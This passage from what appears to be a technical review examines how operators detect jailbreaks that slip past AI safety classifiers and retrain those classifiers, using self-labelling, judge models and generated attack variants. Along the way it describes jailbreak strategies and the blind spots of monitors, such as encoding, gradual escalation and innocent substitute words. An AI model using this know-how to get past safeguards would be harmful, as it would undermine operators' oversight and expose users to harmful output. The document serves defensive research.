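The score also doesn't depend on whether the neighbours are harmful or harmless. After Sangfor trained its classifier on gambling, the training set contained many harmful and harmless gambling questions. A later gambling request will have close neighbours and a low score even if the classifier mislabels it. The method can therefore find requests on unfamiliar topics, but not errors on familiar ones.

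Ming and colleagues use the score only for new content. They consider new forms too varied to detect reliably by automatic means, so staff collect them from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. They write that, even for new content, gaps surface mainly through customers. They do not report how many threats the score found, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works in practice.

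### Testing what a request can do

Piet and colleagues look at a request's effect instead of its appearance. A general-purpose jailbreak is useful to attackers because it works with many harmful questions, and their method, Active Monitoring, tests for exactly that:

1. A moderation tool checks the main model's answers. Only requests that drew a harmful answer go further.
2. A language model separates the harmful question from the wording around it, which it does correctly 95% of the time.
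3. The system inserts ten other harmful questions into the same wording, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the wording as a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers prevents a common error. The small model sometimes ignores the inserted question and answers the original one again, so it may give ten harmful answers that all concern the same harm.

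On ten months of public jailbreaks and real harmless requests, Active Monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests. It found 81.5% of all attempts, including those that drew no harmful answer. Piet and colleagues argue that missing an attempt that drew no harmful answer matters less, because either the main model already resists the jailbreak, or someone tried it with a mild question and the system will probably catch it when someone uses it for something worse.

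The method did less well on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset. It found 51% of the effective AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the effective GCG prompts, while the classifier that Piet and colleagues retrained every week on its own verdicts found only 10% and 14%. Most of the method's failures came from the second step, because the language model struggled to isolate the jailbreak when part of the request was nonsense.

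If the method flagged about 1% of all traffic, its concentration on these new attacks would be between 50 and 80, roughly two to three times what AdaptiveGuard achieved on its own test set. That is still far too low for people to review every flag on a large service. Some false alarms occur because words such as "wound" or "abuse" set off the moderation tool, and others because the small model answers harmful questions without any jailbreak. Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to alert analysts to possible threats, but doubt it is accurate enough to retrain a classifier automatically.

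Piet and colleagues report that Active Monitoring detected 43% of the jailbreaks the classifier missed, which is the most relevant result for a closed loop. Of the missed jailbreaks, 57% drew a harmful answer, and Active Monitoring detected 75% of those. These percentages are promising but probably describe very few cases. With about 3,900 jailbreaks in the dataset and a miss rate of 0.2%, the classifier would have missed seven or eight. Seven misses would match the reported figures, since four of seven is 57% and three of four is 75%.

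Active Monitoring also misses anything that the moderation tool in its first step doesn't flag. The tool may miss an answer that uses innocent words for dangerous ones, or a kind of harm that it doesn't cover. A plainly worded request for gambling advice contains no jailbreak to test, so the method would fail on it even if the tool recognised the answer as harmful. The method also misses jailbreaks that work for only one question. An attacker who knew about the monitoring could write these on purpose, but would have to write a new one for each question.

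### Searching groups of conversations

The methods so far judge requests one at a time, although Sangfor groups the unusual ones afterwards. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations in bulk. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts can browse these groups without reading the conversations. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so three million would cost roughly $1,500.

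To look for classifier errors, Tamkin and colleagues had a judge model rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They then compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed pointed to possible errors. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged conversations in harmless groups, including requests for help with CVs and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

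Comparing the average ratings of groups makes better use of an unreliable judge model than relying on single ratings, because random errors largely cancel out across several hundred conversations. Errors that the judge model shares with the classifier don't cancel out. If neither recognises a kind of harm, a group of conversations containing it gets a low rating and few flags, so the comparison shows no problem. Tamkin and colleagues treated the judge model's ratings as correct, so their comparison could not reveal such cases. A missed flag also doesn't prove that the user got harmful help, because the main model may have refused.

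Clio can find abuse that no classifier could detect from single exchanges. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Anthropic has also run Clio on traffic it had reason to worry about. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, and it then ran Clio on conversations in which the model used that ability. Narrowing the search makes new kinds of misuse easier to see, but someone has to guess in advance where they might appear.

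This approach works poorly for rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A single conversation in which someone gets help with a biological weapon doesn't form a group, yet safety classifiers exist partly to stop this kind of harm.

### Reports from people

People outside the company can recognise a failure without any of these signals, as the bank did when it noticed gambling requests getting past its guardrail. Their reports also tend to include an explanation, which makes the failure easier to confirm.

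Whether a missed attack gets reported depends on who sees the answer. A bank has an interest in reporting misuse of its own assistant. On a public chatbot, the only person who sees a harmful answer is often the one who asked for it, and that person has no reason to report it. User complaints therefore reveal wrong blocks much more readily than missed attacks, and an operator that relied on these complaints alone would keep loosening its classifier.

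Outside researchers partly fill this gap, as the Amazon team did with Fable 5. A bug bounty gives more people a reason to search by paying outsiders for the flaws they report. It can uncover an attack before anyone uses it in production, which searching the logs cannot do. But it attracts reports of the kinds of flaws the company has offered to pay for, and someone who finds a flaw may gain more by keeping it secret.

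Reports from outsiders can also help an operator estimate how many threats it is missing. Suppose that monitoring finds 20 threats in a year, outsiders report 15, and five appear on both lists. Monitoring found five of the 15 that outsiders reported, which suggests that it finds about a third of all threats and that the total is about 60. The two lists contain 30 different threats, so about 30 more would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same conspicuous threats, the true total is higher.

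### What an operator may read and learn from

Most of these searches need stored conversations, which operators often aren't allowed to keep or use freely. Permission to classify a live conversation doesn't imply permission to store it, let staff read it, or train on it.

At Anthropic, the limits differed between customers, according to Tamkin and colleagues in December 2024. Their published analysis covered only individual users of Claude.ai, not business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic also ran Clio on part of its API traffic, which comes from software that developers build on its models. It excluded some accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. By default, Anthropic did not train its generative models on user conversations. That wording leaves it unclear whether a company may train a safety classifier on them, since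 a classifier may be a language model but doesn't write answers for users.

Privacy protections also make rare attacks harder to find. In its general research, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, because a small group might identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. A model then audits each group's description and removes those that reveal private details. For safety work, Anthropic switches off both the minimum size and the audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. These exceptions are hard to avoid, because a new attack starts out as a small group and the company needs to know which accounts are behind it.

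Stronger privacy would worsen the conflict. *Urania* (2025) points out that earlier systems of this kind offer no formal privacy guarantee, and proposes one based on differential privacy. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the published result only very slightly. This protects the person, but it also prevents the result from revealing a single attacker. An operator could use such a system to study broad trends but would need a less private one to find rare attacks.

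Contracts that forbid storing traffic create a more lasting gap, because the operator can screen this traffic as it passes but can't search it later. If an attack appears only there, the operator will probably learn of it only from the customer. A trustworthy customer may still have untrustworthy users, since a company with such a contract can run a public chatbot. When the operator repairs its classifier, these customers get the new version too, but it was trained on other traffic and may work less well on theirs.

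Limits on how long an operator keeps data have a milder effect. If an operator deletes logs after 30 days and learns of an attack 45 days after it began, the operator can't tell who used the attack in the first two weeks or collect examples from that period.

The same restrictions make outside research difficult. Piet and colleagues write that the most accurate test of a detector would use AI companies' traffic, but that privacy rules prevent researchers from getting it. They instead built their dataset from public sources, and used votes on a website that listed jailbreaks to estimate how often people used each one.

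A customer that can't share its logs could run the search on its own systems, then send the operator a description of the threat and some invented examples.

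## Can models supply the labels?

A search of production traffic finds items that may be harmful, and each needs a label before a classifier can learn from it. Human labels are the most trusted but the slowest to get. The cheapest alternative is self-labelling, which means retraining the classifier on its own predictions as if they were correct. An operator can also have a judge model label the items.

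Piet and colleagues found that, over ten months of jailbreaks, retraining a classifier on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on true ones. This is surprising because a classifier seems to have little to learn from items it already labels correctly, and retraining on items it labels wrongly reinforces its mistakes.

### Ten months of self-labelling

Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random and added a different harmful question to each. On average, half the draws favoured templates with many votes, as a novice might, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user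 might. Most of the remaining jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

The researchers first trained the classifier, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on one month of human-labelled data. The classifier then labelled each week's new requests, and the researchers retrained it on everything collected so far. For comparison, they left one version unchanged and retrained another every week on the true labels.

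At a false-block rate of 0.1%, the unchanged version caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, and both retrained versions caught 99.7%. On 3,900 jailbreaks, that means about 160 misses for the unchanged version and 12 for each retrained one. In the final month, the self-labelled version still caught 99.7%, while the unchanged one had dropped to 94.5%.

Self-labelling did much worse when the researchers changed the conditions:

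| Variation | False-block rate | Recall, no retraining | Recall, true labels | Recall, self-labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main experiment | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week of initial labels | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
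| Model a third the size | 1% | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Only the final layer trained | 1% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

With only a week of initial labels, the self-labelled classifier could not reach a false-block rate of 0.1%, and retraining it less often removed the remaining benefit. With a full month of initial labels, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining in the final month. True labels brought recall to at least 99.6% in every row, so the classifier's own labels caused the poor results, not the smaller models or the longer intervals.

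To save computing time, the researchers also tried retraining only on the items the classifier was least certain about. At a false-block rate of 1%, recall fell from 99.8% with all the data to 97.8% with the most uncertain half and 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth. Without retraining, the classifier reached 98.0%. Uncertain items are the ones the classifier is most likely to mislabel, so this selection discarded most of the correct labels and kept the wrong ones.

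The researchers ran the main experiment ten times but each variation only once, and the unchanged classifier's recall had a margin of error of two percentage points, so small differences between self-labelling and no retraining may be due to chance. The gap of four or five points between self-labels and true labels on the smaller models is less likely to be due to chance.

### How demanding was the test?

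The researchers drew the 3,000 JailbreakChat jailbreaks from a pool of only 76 templates and never used two of them. Each of the other 74 appears about 40 times on average, with only the harmful question changed. Once the classifier recognised a template, it could classify many more prompts correctly. The templates also resemble one another, so a new template built from stock phrases is only partly new. When Piet and colleagues searched JailbreakHub for such phrases, including "if you have understood", they found 318 likely general-purpose jailbreaks and confirmed 223 of them by hand.

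The data contains few borderline items. The researchers discarded harmless role-play, jailbreaks that work for only one question, and harmful questions without a jailbreak from JailbreakHub. This made sense because they were studying general-purpose jailbreaks and wanted harmless requests typical of ordinary use. But a classifier that labels its own training data is most likely to mislabel these items. The jailbreaks and the harmless requests also come mostly from different sources, so the classifier may have partly learned to distinguish the sources.

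The most important simplification is that attackers don't react to the classifier. People on JailbreakChat voted for templates that worked on ChatGPT, and nobody was trying to get past the paper's detector. In a live product, users would drop the templates that the classifier blocks and share the ones that get through. The classifier labels those templates harmless, so each round of self-labelling would train it to do so with more confidence.

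### Labels when harm is rare

Harmful items make up 17% of the dataset, far more than in ordinary traffic. This makes the labels look much more reliable than they would be in production. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *q* the false-block rate, then

wrong share of harmful labels = (1 − *b*)*q* / [(1 − *b*)*q* + *br*].

Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-block rate of 0.1%, and let it label a million items:

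| | 17% harmful | One in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful items labelled harmful | 153,000 | 90 |
| Harmless items labelled harmful | 830 | 1,000 |
| Wrong share of harmful labels | 0.5% | 92% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Raising its recall to 99.7% would only lower the 92% to 91%, because nearly all the wrong labels come from harmless traffic. To bring the wrong share to 5% at the lower base rate, the classifier would have to mislabel at most about one harmless item in 210,000. A dataset with 19,650 harmless requests is too small to show whether any classifier meets that limit.

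The items labelled harmless are wrong far less often. At the lower base rate, only ten of about 999,000 are mislabelled, but those ten are attacks that the operator wanted the classifier to learn.

Wrong labels also do more damage when they resemble one another. If most of the 1,000 false alarms are questions from crime novelists, retraining raises the classifier's scores for such questions, and it flags more of them in the next round. An operator can guard against this by labelling an item "harmful" only if it scores well above the blocking threshold, and leaving items just above the threshold unlabelled. This makes the "harmful" labels more accurate, but they cover mainly attacks that the classifier already recognises.

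### Why self-labels can follow gradual change

The classifier's own labels can still be enough to keep it current, as Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) explain in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Harmful and harmless items can be pictured as two groups of points separated by a boundary. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. If the traffic changes and every point moves by less than the margin, no point crosses the boundary, so the old classifier still labels them all correctly. Retraining on these labels moves the boundary back to the middle of the gap between the groups, which restores the margin before the next change.

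*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes one such round as

*h*ₜ = argmin over *f* of Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *h*ₜ₋₁(*x*)).

Here *h*ₜ₋₁ is the old classifier, the sum runs over the new items *x*, and ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing with the old classifier's label. The new classifier *h*ₜ is the candidate *f* with the smallest total penalty. The formula uses no true labels, so the classifier learns about the new traffic only from where the points now lie.

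Training must also push the new classifier away from the old one, which already agrees perfectly with its own labels. It can do this by favouring a wide margin and by turning each score into a firm yes or no. In Kumar and colleagues' test on handwritten digits that gradually rotated, accuracy was 84% with both methods. It fell to 46% without the techniques that encourage a margin, and to 44% when the classifier learned from its raw scores instead of firm labels.

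Real classifiers start with some mistakes. For a simple class of models that draw a straight boundary, Kumar and colleagues prove a limit on how much one round can add to them:

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − *ρ*/*γ*)] × old loss + *α*\* + sampling error.

The loss lies between 0 and 1 and penalises verdicts that are wrong or only just right. Here *ρ* is the furthest that items move between rounds, *γ* is the margin, and *α*\* is the lowest loss that any classifier of this type could have on the new items. The factor in front of the old loss is 4 if items move by half the margin and 20 if they move by nine tenths of it. Once they move by the whole margin, there is no guarantee.

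Because the factor applies again in every round, the limit grows exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct an example in which the loss doubles every two rounds, even with unlimited data. It would rise from 0.001 to 0.5 in 20 rounds, or less than five months of weekly retraining. The jailbreak experiment ran for about twice as many rounds, and nothing like this worst case happened. Self-labelling also carries some risk when traffic doesn't change, because the limit still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The theory covers much simpler models than the language models used as safety classifiers, so its numbers don't apply to them directly.

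Its explanation seems to hold beyond those models. Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to classify the gender of pupils in school portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-labelling the later portraits directly raised this to 77%, while self-labelling through the intervening decades in order raised it to 84%. On the rotating digits, accuracy was 33% with the direct method and 88% with the gradual one.

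In the experiment most relevant to safety classifiers, the researchers kept the upright digits and the strongly rotated ones, left out everything in between, and slowly raised the share of rotated digits from round to round. Each rotated digit was still as unfamiliar as in the direct jump, and accuracy was no better, at 33.5%. A new jailbreak technique can spread in the same way, from a few users to many. If the classifier mislabels it on the first day, a slow spread doesn't help. This fits the self-labelled classifier's poor results on AutoDAN and GCG.

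The templates in *JailbreaksOverTime* also arrived suddenly, because the researchers introduced each one on the day it had the most votes. Piet and colleagues attribute their success to the slow drift of jailbreaks. In the theory's terms, most new templates were close enough to old ones for the classifier to label them correctly on arrival. The unchanged classifier had never been trained on most of the later templates, yet its recall was 95.8%, which supports this reading.

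The proof also assumes that the share of harmful items stays constant, but in production traffic it can jump overnight when a jailbreak becomes popular.

### What happened to malware detectors

Malware researchers have tried self-labelling for longer, and malware writers do change their programs to avoid detection. *DroidEvolver* (2019) describes an Android malware detector that updated itself "without any human involvement". The researchers tested it on 33,294 harmless and 34,722 malicious apps, a roughly even split.

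*Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) removed several sources of bias from that test. The detector's performance then dropped quickly because it was, in their words, poisoning itself. It trained on its own mistakes and made more of them. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) identifies the unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps as one of the biases. The same mechanism produces the 92% in the calculation above. Kan and colleagues built a sturdier version, DroidEvolver++, and concluded that self-labelling was still promising if done with great care.

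Later tests show that self-labelling can fail badly. When Alam and colleagues ran DroidEvolver++ on a set of PDF files, it flagged 19% of the harmless ones, while detectors without updates flagged less than 0.2%. Another self-labelling method flagged 92% of the harmless files in a set of Windows programs.

Alam and colleagues tried to prevent this in their method, ADAPT. It labels an item only if the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold, with separate thresholds for malicious and harmless labels. Malware changes faster than harmless software, so detectors are usually less confident about it, and a single threshold would select too little of it. Both thresholds move with the detector's average confidence on the latest data. ADAPT also trains the detector on artificially varied examples and on blends of two examples, partly to keep it from becoming overconfident.

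These are the F1 scores for one type of detector, which combines many decision trees:

| Test data | Malicious share | No updates | Self-labels (ADAPT) | True labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Android apps, 2020–21 | 4% | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2013–18 | 7% | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| PDF files | 13% | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Windows programs (BODMAS) | 46% | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows programs (EMBER) | 53% | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |

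Self-labels matched or nearly matched true labels where the detector's performance had hardly declined. On the two Android datasets, where it had declined sharply, self-labels recovered about half of the loss in one and a third in the other. Those datasets also have the lowest share of malware, so the table can't separate the effect of faster drift from that of rarer harm. The comparison slightly favours self-labelling, because the versions with true labels didn't use the artificial examples. ADAPT also needed true labels from a validation period to tune its settings in most of the datasets.

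On the Android apps from 2013 to 2018, the performance of a self-labelling method called Insomnia held steady for about two years and then declined sharply. The jailbreak experiment lasted ten months, so it may have been too short to reveal a similar decline.

Filtering the labels helps, but some errors remain. In *LFreeDA* (2025), a detector labelled Windows malware newer than its training data with an average accuracy of 79.8%, so about one label in five was wrong. Keeping only confident labels on items typical of their class improved the accuracy by 8.4%.

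A small amount of human labelling can achieve much more. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) began with a detector whose F1 score fell from 99 to 76 within six months. Each month they let analysts label a fixed number of new apps, then retrained the detector on those apps.

Their system chooses the apps by treating the detector's verdict on each one as correct and comparing the app with its nearest neighbours in the training data. If the neighbours have conflicting labels, or the detector's score is close to the middle, the system sends the app to an analyst. In one example, the system selected an app from an unknown malware family because it fell between the malicious and harmless groups. Two altered apps from a familiar family fell close to other members of that family and needed no human label. The system can still miss a new family whose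 apps fall among the harmless ones. With a standard training method, this happened to about half of the apps in one new family. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by training the detector to treat different malware families as somewhat alike.

With 50 human labels a month, or 1% to 3% of new apps, F1 averaged 89 on the apps from 2013 to 2018 and 80 on the newer ones. With no new human labels, ADAPT scored at best 77 and 57 on the same collections. Alam and colleagues had removed duplicate apps, which probably made their test somewhat harder, but the gap is large. Further labels brought smaller gains. On the older apps, the miss rate was 15% with 50 labels a month, 9% with 200 and 8% with 400.

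Chen and colleagues simulated the analysts in this study, using labels from VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs. They assumed that these verdicts become correct over time. Their detector therefore got good labels without delay. Safety classifiers have no equivalent source. Analysts can run a suspicious program in isolation and watch what it does, but whether a chemistry question is harmful depends partly on the operator's policy.

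### Judge models

A judge model can correct the classifier only if it has some advantage over it, such as being larger, reading the written policy, seeing the main model's answer or spending longer on each item. When designing Active Monitoring, a method for detecting jailbreaks by their effects, Piet and colleagues considered using their own classifier to pick out harmful answers. They chose an outside moderation tool instead because their classifier would have missed the same items again.

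They tested six tools for this job, including several open classifiers and a small general-purpose OpenAI model. OpenAI's moderation service was the most accurate and had the lowest false-positive rate, 1.14%. That is low enough to screen items for further tests, but if the service labelled all traffic and one item in 10,000 was harmful, more than 99% of the items it labelled harmful would be harmless. Models available in 2026 are stronger than those of early 2025 and probably make fewer mistakes, but their false-positive rate would have to be more than a thousand times lower to bring that share below 5%.

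The judge is much more useful if it labels only what the classifier has flagged. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 90 harmful items and 1,000 harmless ones. A judge that recognises 90% of the harmful items and wrongly confirms 1.14% of the harmless ones would confirm 81 harmful items and 11 harmless ones. Harmless items therefore fall from 92% of those flagged to 12% of those confirmed.

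This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, which is unlikely. Both are usually language models trained on similar text, so if one wrongly flags a medical question, the other may well do the same. If the judge repeats a tenth of the classifier's false alarms, 55% of the flags it confirms are wrong. If it repeats half of them, 86% are wrong. The overlap can be especially large when the judge also labelled the classifier's original training data, because the classifier then learned the judge's mistakes, and agreement between the two is weak evidence that a label is correct.

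Finding missed attacks among the items the classifier let through is harder, as one of Piet and colleagues' results shows. They used Active Monitoring to label everything their classifier had classified as harmless, with no human check. Recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, and the false-block rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. On their dataset, this means the method blocked about four more jailbreaks and 20 more harmless requests. Roughly five of every six labels it changed were therefore wrong, although rounding makes this figure imprecise. The share of wrong changes would be much higher in traffic with fewer attacks.

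A judge may also detect something other than what the classifier has to learn to detect. While cleaning the WildChat data, Piet and colleagues generated an answer to each request and ran the moderation service on the answers. The service flagged about 1,200 answers, and when the researchers read all the corresponding requests, they found 54 jailbreaks. Many of the other answers may have been offensive or harmful by the service's own standard, so those flags were not necessarily errors. But as jailbreak labels, more than 95% of the flags would have been wrong.

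Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how a judge handles borderline items. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 95% of the items in a test are easy and the rest are borderline, and that the judge labels 99% of the easy items and 70% of the borderline ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is about 97.6%. A loop that trains its classifier on near-boundary examples would draw mainly on the borderline items, where 30% of the labels would be wrong. The same problem arises whenever the training items are harder than the test items. An operator should therefore measure a judge on the kind of items it will actually label, and separately for each category of harm.

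### When people disagree

Human labels are imperfect too. JailbreakHub's creators had labelled prompts as jailbreaks for their own research. Piet and colleagues removed duplicates from these and checked the remaining 2,674 against their own definition of a jailbreak, partly by hand and partly with keyword searches. Only 938, or 35%, met that definition.

Most of the difference came from the definition. At least 1,036 of the rejected prompts were role-play scenarios written to obtain explicit stories. They don't work with other harmful questions, so they fall outside a definition limited to general-purpose jailbreaks. An operator that forbids explicit content might want its classifier to block them all. Combining the two sets of labels without noticing the difference in definitions would teach a classifier contradictory rules.

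People who apply the same rule can also disagree, either because someone makes a mistake or because the rule doesn't settle the case. A majority vote corrects many of the mistakes. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. An unclear rule needs a different remedy. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a policy that forbids "instructions for weapons" covers a museum's account of how gunsmiths worked. More votes would measure that disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. Someone has to decide what the policy means and write it down so that the annotators and the judge model can apply it.

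Disagreement also limits what an operator can learn about a judge. Suppose again that annotators are right 90% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with a single annotator on only 90% of items. A judge that was as accurate as the annotator, but made mistakes independently, would agree on 82%. An operator that saw 82% agreement might therefore reject a judge that was no worse than its own staff. Having several annotators label each item and discuss the cases on which they differ gives a better standard.

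Piet and colleagues avoided one such dispute by requiring their classifier to block jailbreaks that work but allowing it to label failed attempts either way. This would be less suitable for an operator that wants to identify people who keep trying jailbreaks.

### Where human labels help most

Human labelling of the initial training set is especially worthwhile if the classifier will later label its own data. In the jailbreak experiment, three extra weeks of human labels at the start (about 1,800 items) cut the later miss rate from 2.7% to 0.2% at a false-block rate of 0.3%. Labelling those items would take about 30 hours at a minute each.

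A classifier learns most from the items it is uncertain about, provided their labels are right. This would explain why retraining the self-labelled jailbreak classifier on uncertain items alone made it worse, while sending such items to analysts made the malware detector much better. Alam and colleagues combined human labels for selected apps with self-labels for others, and got better results on Android malware than the previous best method did with the same number of human labels.

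People can save a great deal of time by labelling groups of similar examples. The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat would take 50 hours to read one by one. Sorting them by template and reading one example of each would take little more than an hour. Sangfor's staff similarly confirm a whole cluster at once. One wrong label then affects the whole group, so it's worth reading a few members far from the centre.

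None of these methods would find an error that the classifier and the judge share with high confidence. To find such errors, people have to check a random sample of the labels on which the two agree. If they read 300 items that both models labelled harmful and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such labels are wrong. The check takes about five hours, and the operator has to repeat it when the judge, the policy or the traffic changes.

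## Can a few examples become a working defence?

When staff confirm a new attack, they usually have only a handful of examples. A classifier retrained on those alone may memorise their wording and miss the next version of the attack. Operators such as Sangfor therefore use a language model to write many variants of each example, then train the classifier on both the originals and the variants.

The method goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper written partly at Anthropic. The paper points out that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. It therefore proposes watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a defence that resists all of them from the start.

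### From one attack to a thousand variants

Peng and colleagues gave a language model one successful jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new prompt applying it to the new request. If the original hid a question about fraud in the plot of a thriller, a variant might hide a question about weapons in a detective story. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy, spread evenly over different kinds of harm.

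Nobody has to label the variants, because each one inherits the label "harmful" from the request it is meant to carry. But the label is wrong if the rewriting removes the harm. In one example from the paper, the model had to write a jailbreak asking for bomb-making instructions, but wrote a request for help with a device that warns a community of emergencies. In another, it had to encode a request about hacking into a network, and the decoded text ends by asking how to "ensure secure access". Peng and colleagues report many such failures but don't say what share of the variants they make up.

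These errors matter because harmless requests that closely resemble attacks are the ones the classifier most needs to label correctly. Suppose 200 of 1,000 variants are no longer harmful. If a second model checks them all, removes 90% of the harmless ones and wrongly discards 5% of the harmful ones, 760 harmful variants and 20 harmless ones remain, and the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 2.6%.

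Such checks don't help if the original example was mislabelled. If staff wrongly confirm a harmless request as an attack, the generating model can produce a thousand more examples with the same wrong label.

### What one example achieved

Peng and colleagues tested the method against six attack strategies. One has an attacking model keep rewriting a request until it works, and another hides the request in a task such as completing a computer program. The others encode the request, lead a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic, fill the prompt with examples of harmful answers, or ask the main model to add a warning instead of refusing. For each strategy, the researchers also prepared a modified version, such as one with a different encoding, and kept it out of the defences' training data.

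They compared five defences, all of which used the generated variants:

- retraining an existing classifier, Llama Guard 2;
- training a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts;
- showing Llama Guard 2 the five most similar stored attacks along with each new request;
- filtering requests with text patterns that a language model had written;
- adding a reminder to each request that tells the main model to consider its principles.

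Retraining worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold and of the modified versions more than 15-fold. For every 1,000 attacks that had worked before the update, about four would still work if they were of the same kind, and about 64 if they were modified versions. The text patterns also did well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on the modified versions, as one would expect of a filter that matches wording.

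After retraining, the researchers reset the classifier's threshold so that the system would refuse as many harmless requests as before. On new requests from WildChat, refusals rose only slightly. But the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier probably did well partly because it had adapted to that collection. Automated tools had also removed inappropriate content from the version of WildChat they used, so it probably contained few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would treat requests from a novelist or a chemistry student.

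The number of variants mattered more than the strength of the model that generated them. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over both kinds of test. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, 1.3% succeeded, a ninefold reduction. Moving from the weakest generating model, with 8 billion parameters, to the strongest, with 405 billion, lowered attack success by only about 40%, and the improvement was not steady. Peng and colleagues suggest that other qualities of the model also matter, such as how varied its output is and how readily it complies with requests to write jailbreaks.

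Even if only 1.3% of attacks succeed, a persistent attacker may still get through. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 48%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a test that counts single attempts still makes a defence look stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying.

Other detectors have learned from few examples without generated variants. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested detectors for models that process images and text on conversations that gradually turn harmful. The detectors failed without training examples of this attack but improved sharply with five to ten, and they remained reliable on the original test data. Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed a median of four updates to adapt to a new attack,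 twice as many as AdaptiveGuard.

### Finding the first example

*Rapid Response* assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has reached the user, even if checking answers as the model writes them would be too slow or expensive. In the experiments, the researchers used a language model to judge which attacks had succeeded and treated its judgements as correct.

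Later work only partly supports this assumption. AdaptiveGuard and Piet and colleagues' Active Monitoring method miss some kinds of attack, and GuardrailAgent's output check caught only 16% of the jailbreaks that its input check had missed.

Low detection rates do less harm when one example is enough to repair the classifier. If every use of a new jailbreak had an independent 16% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of 20 uses would be 97%. In practice, detection failures are often not independent. If a monitor can't recognise answers that replace dangerous words with innocent ones, it may miss all 20, leaving the operator with no example to use for the repair.

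Some harm also happens before the operator repairs the classifier. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse where each failure does little damage, or where the attacker needs a working jailbreak for a long time. If a single answer could cause a disaster, repairing the classifier afterwards would not be enough. How well rapid response prevents serious harm depends largely on whether people try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, which would give the operator a chance to notice it before someone uses it for something dangerous.

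### Training against a simulated attacker

An operator can also invent attacks and train on them before anyone uses them in production. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an attack generator and a classifier improve against each other. The generator keeps a pool of strategies for disguising requests. The pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies as the system collected ideas from public sources and modified existing ones. The generator learns from its failures which strategies to combine against the current classifier.

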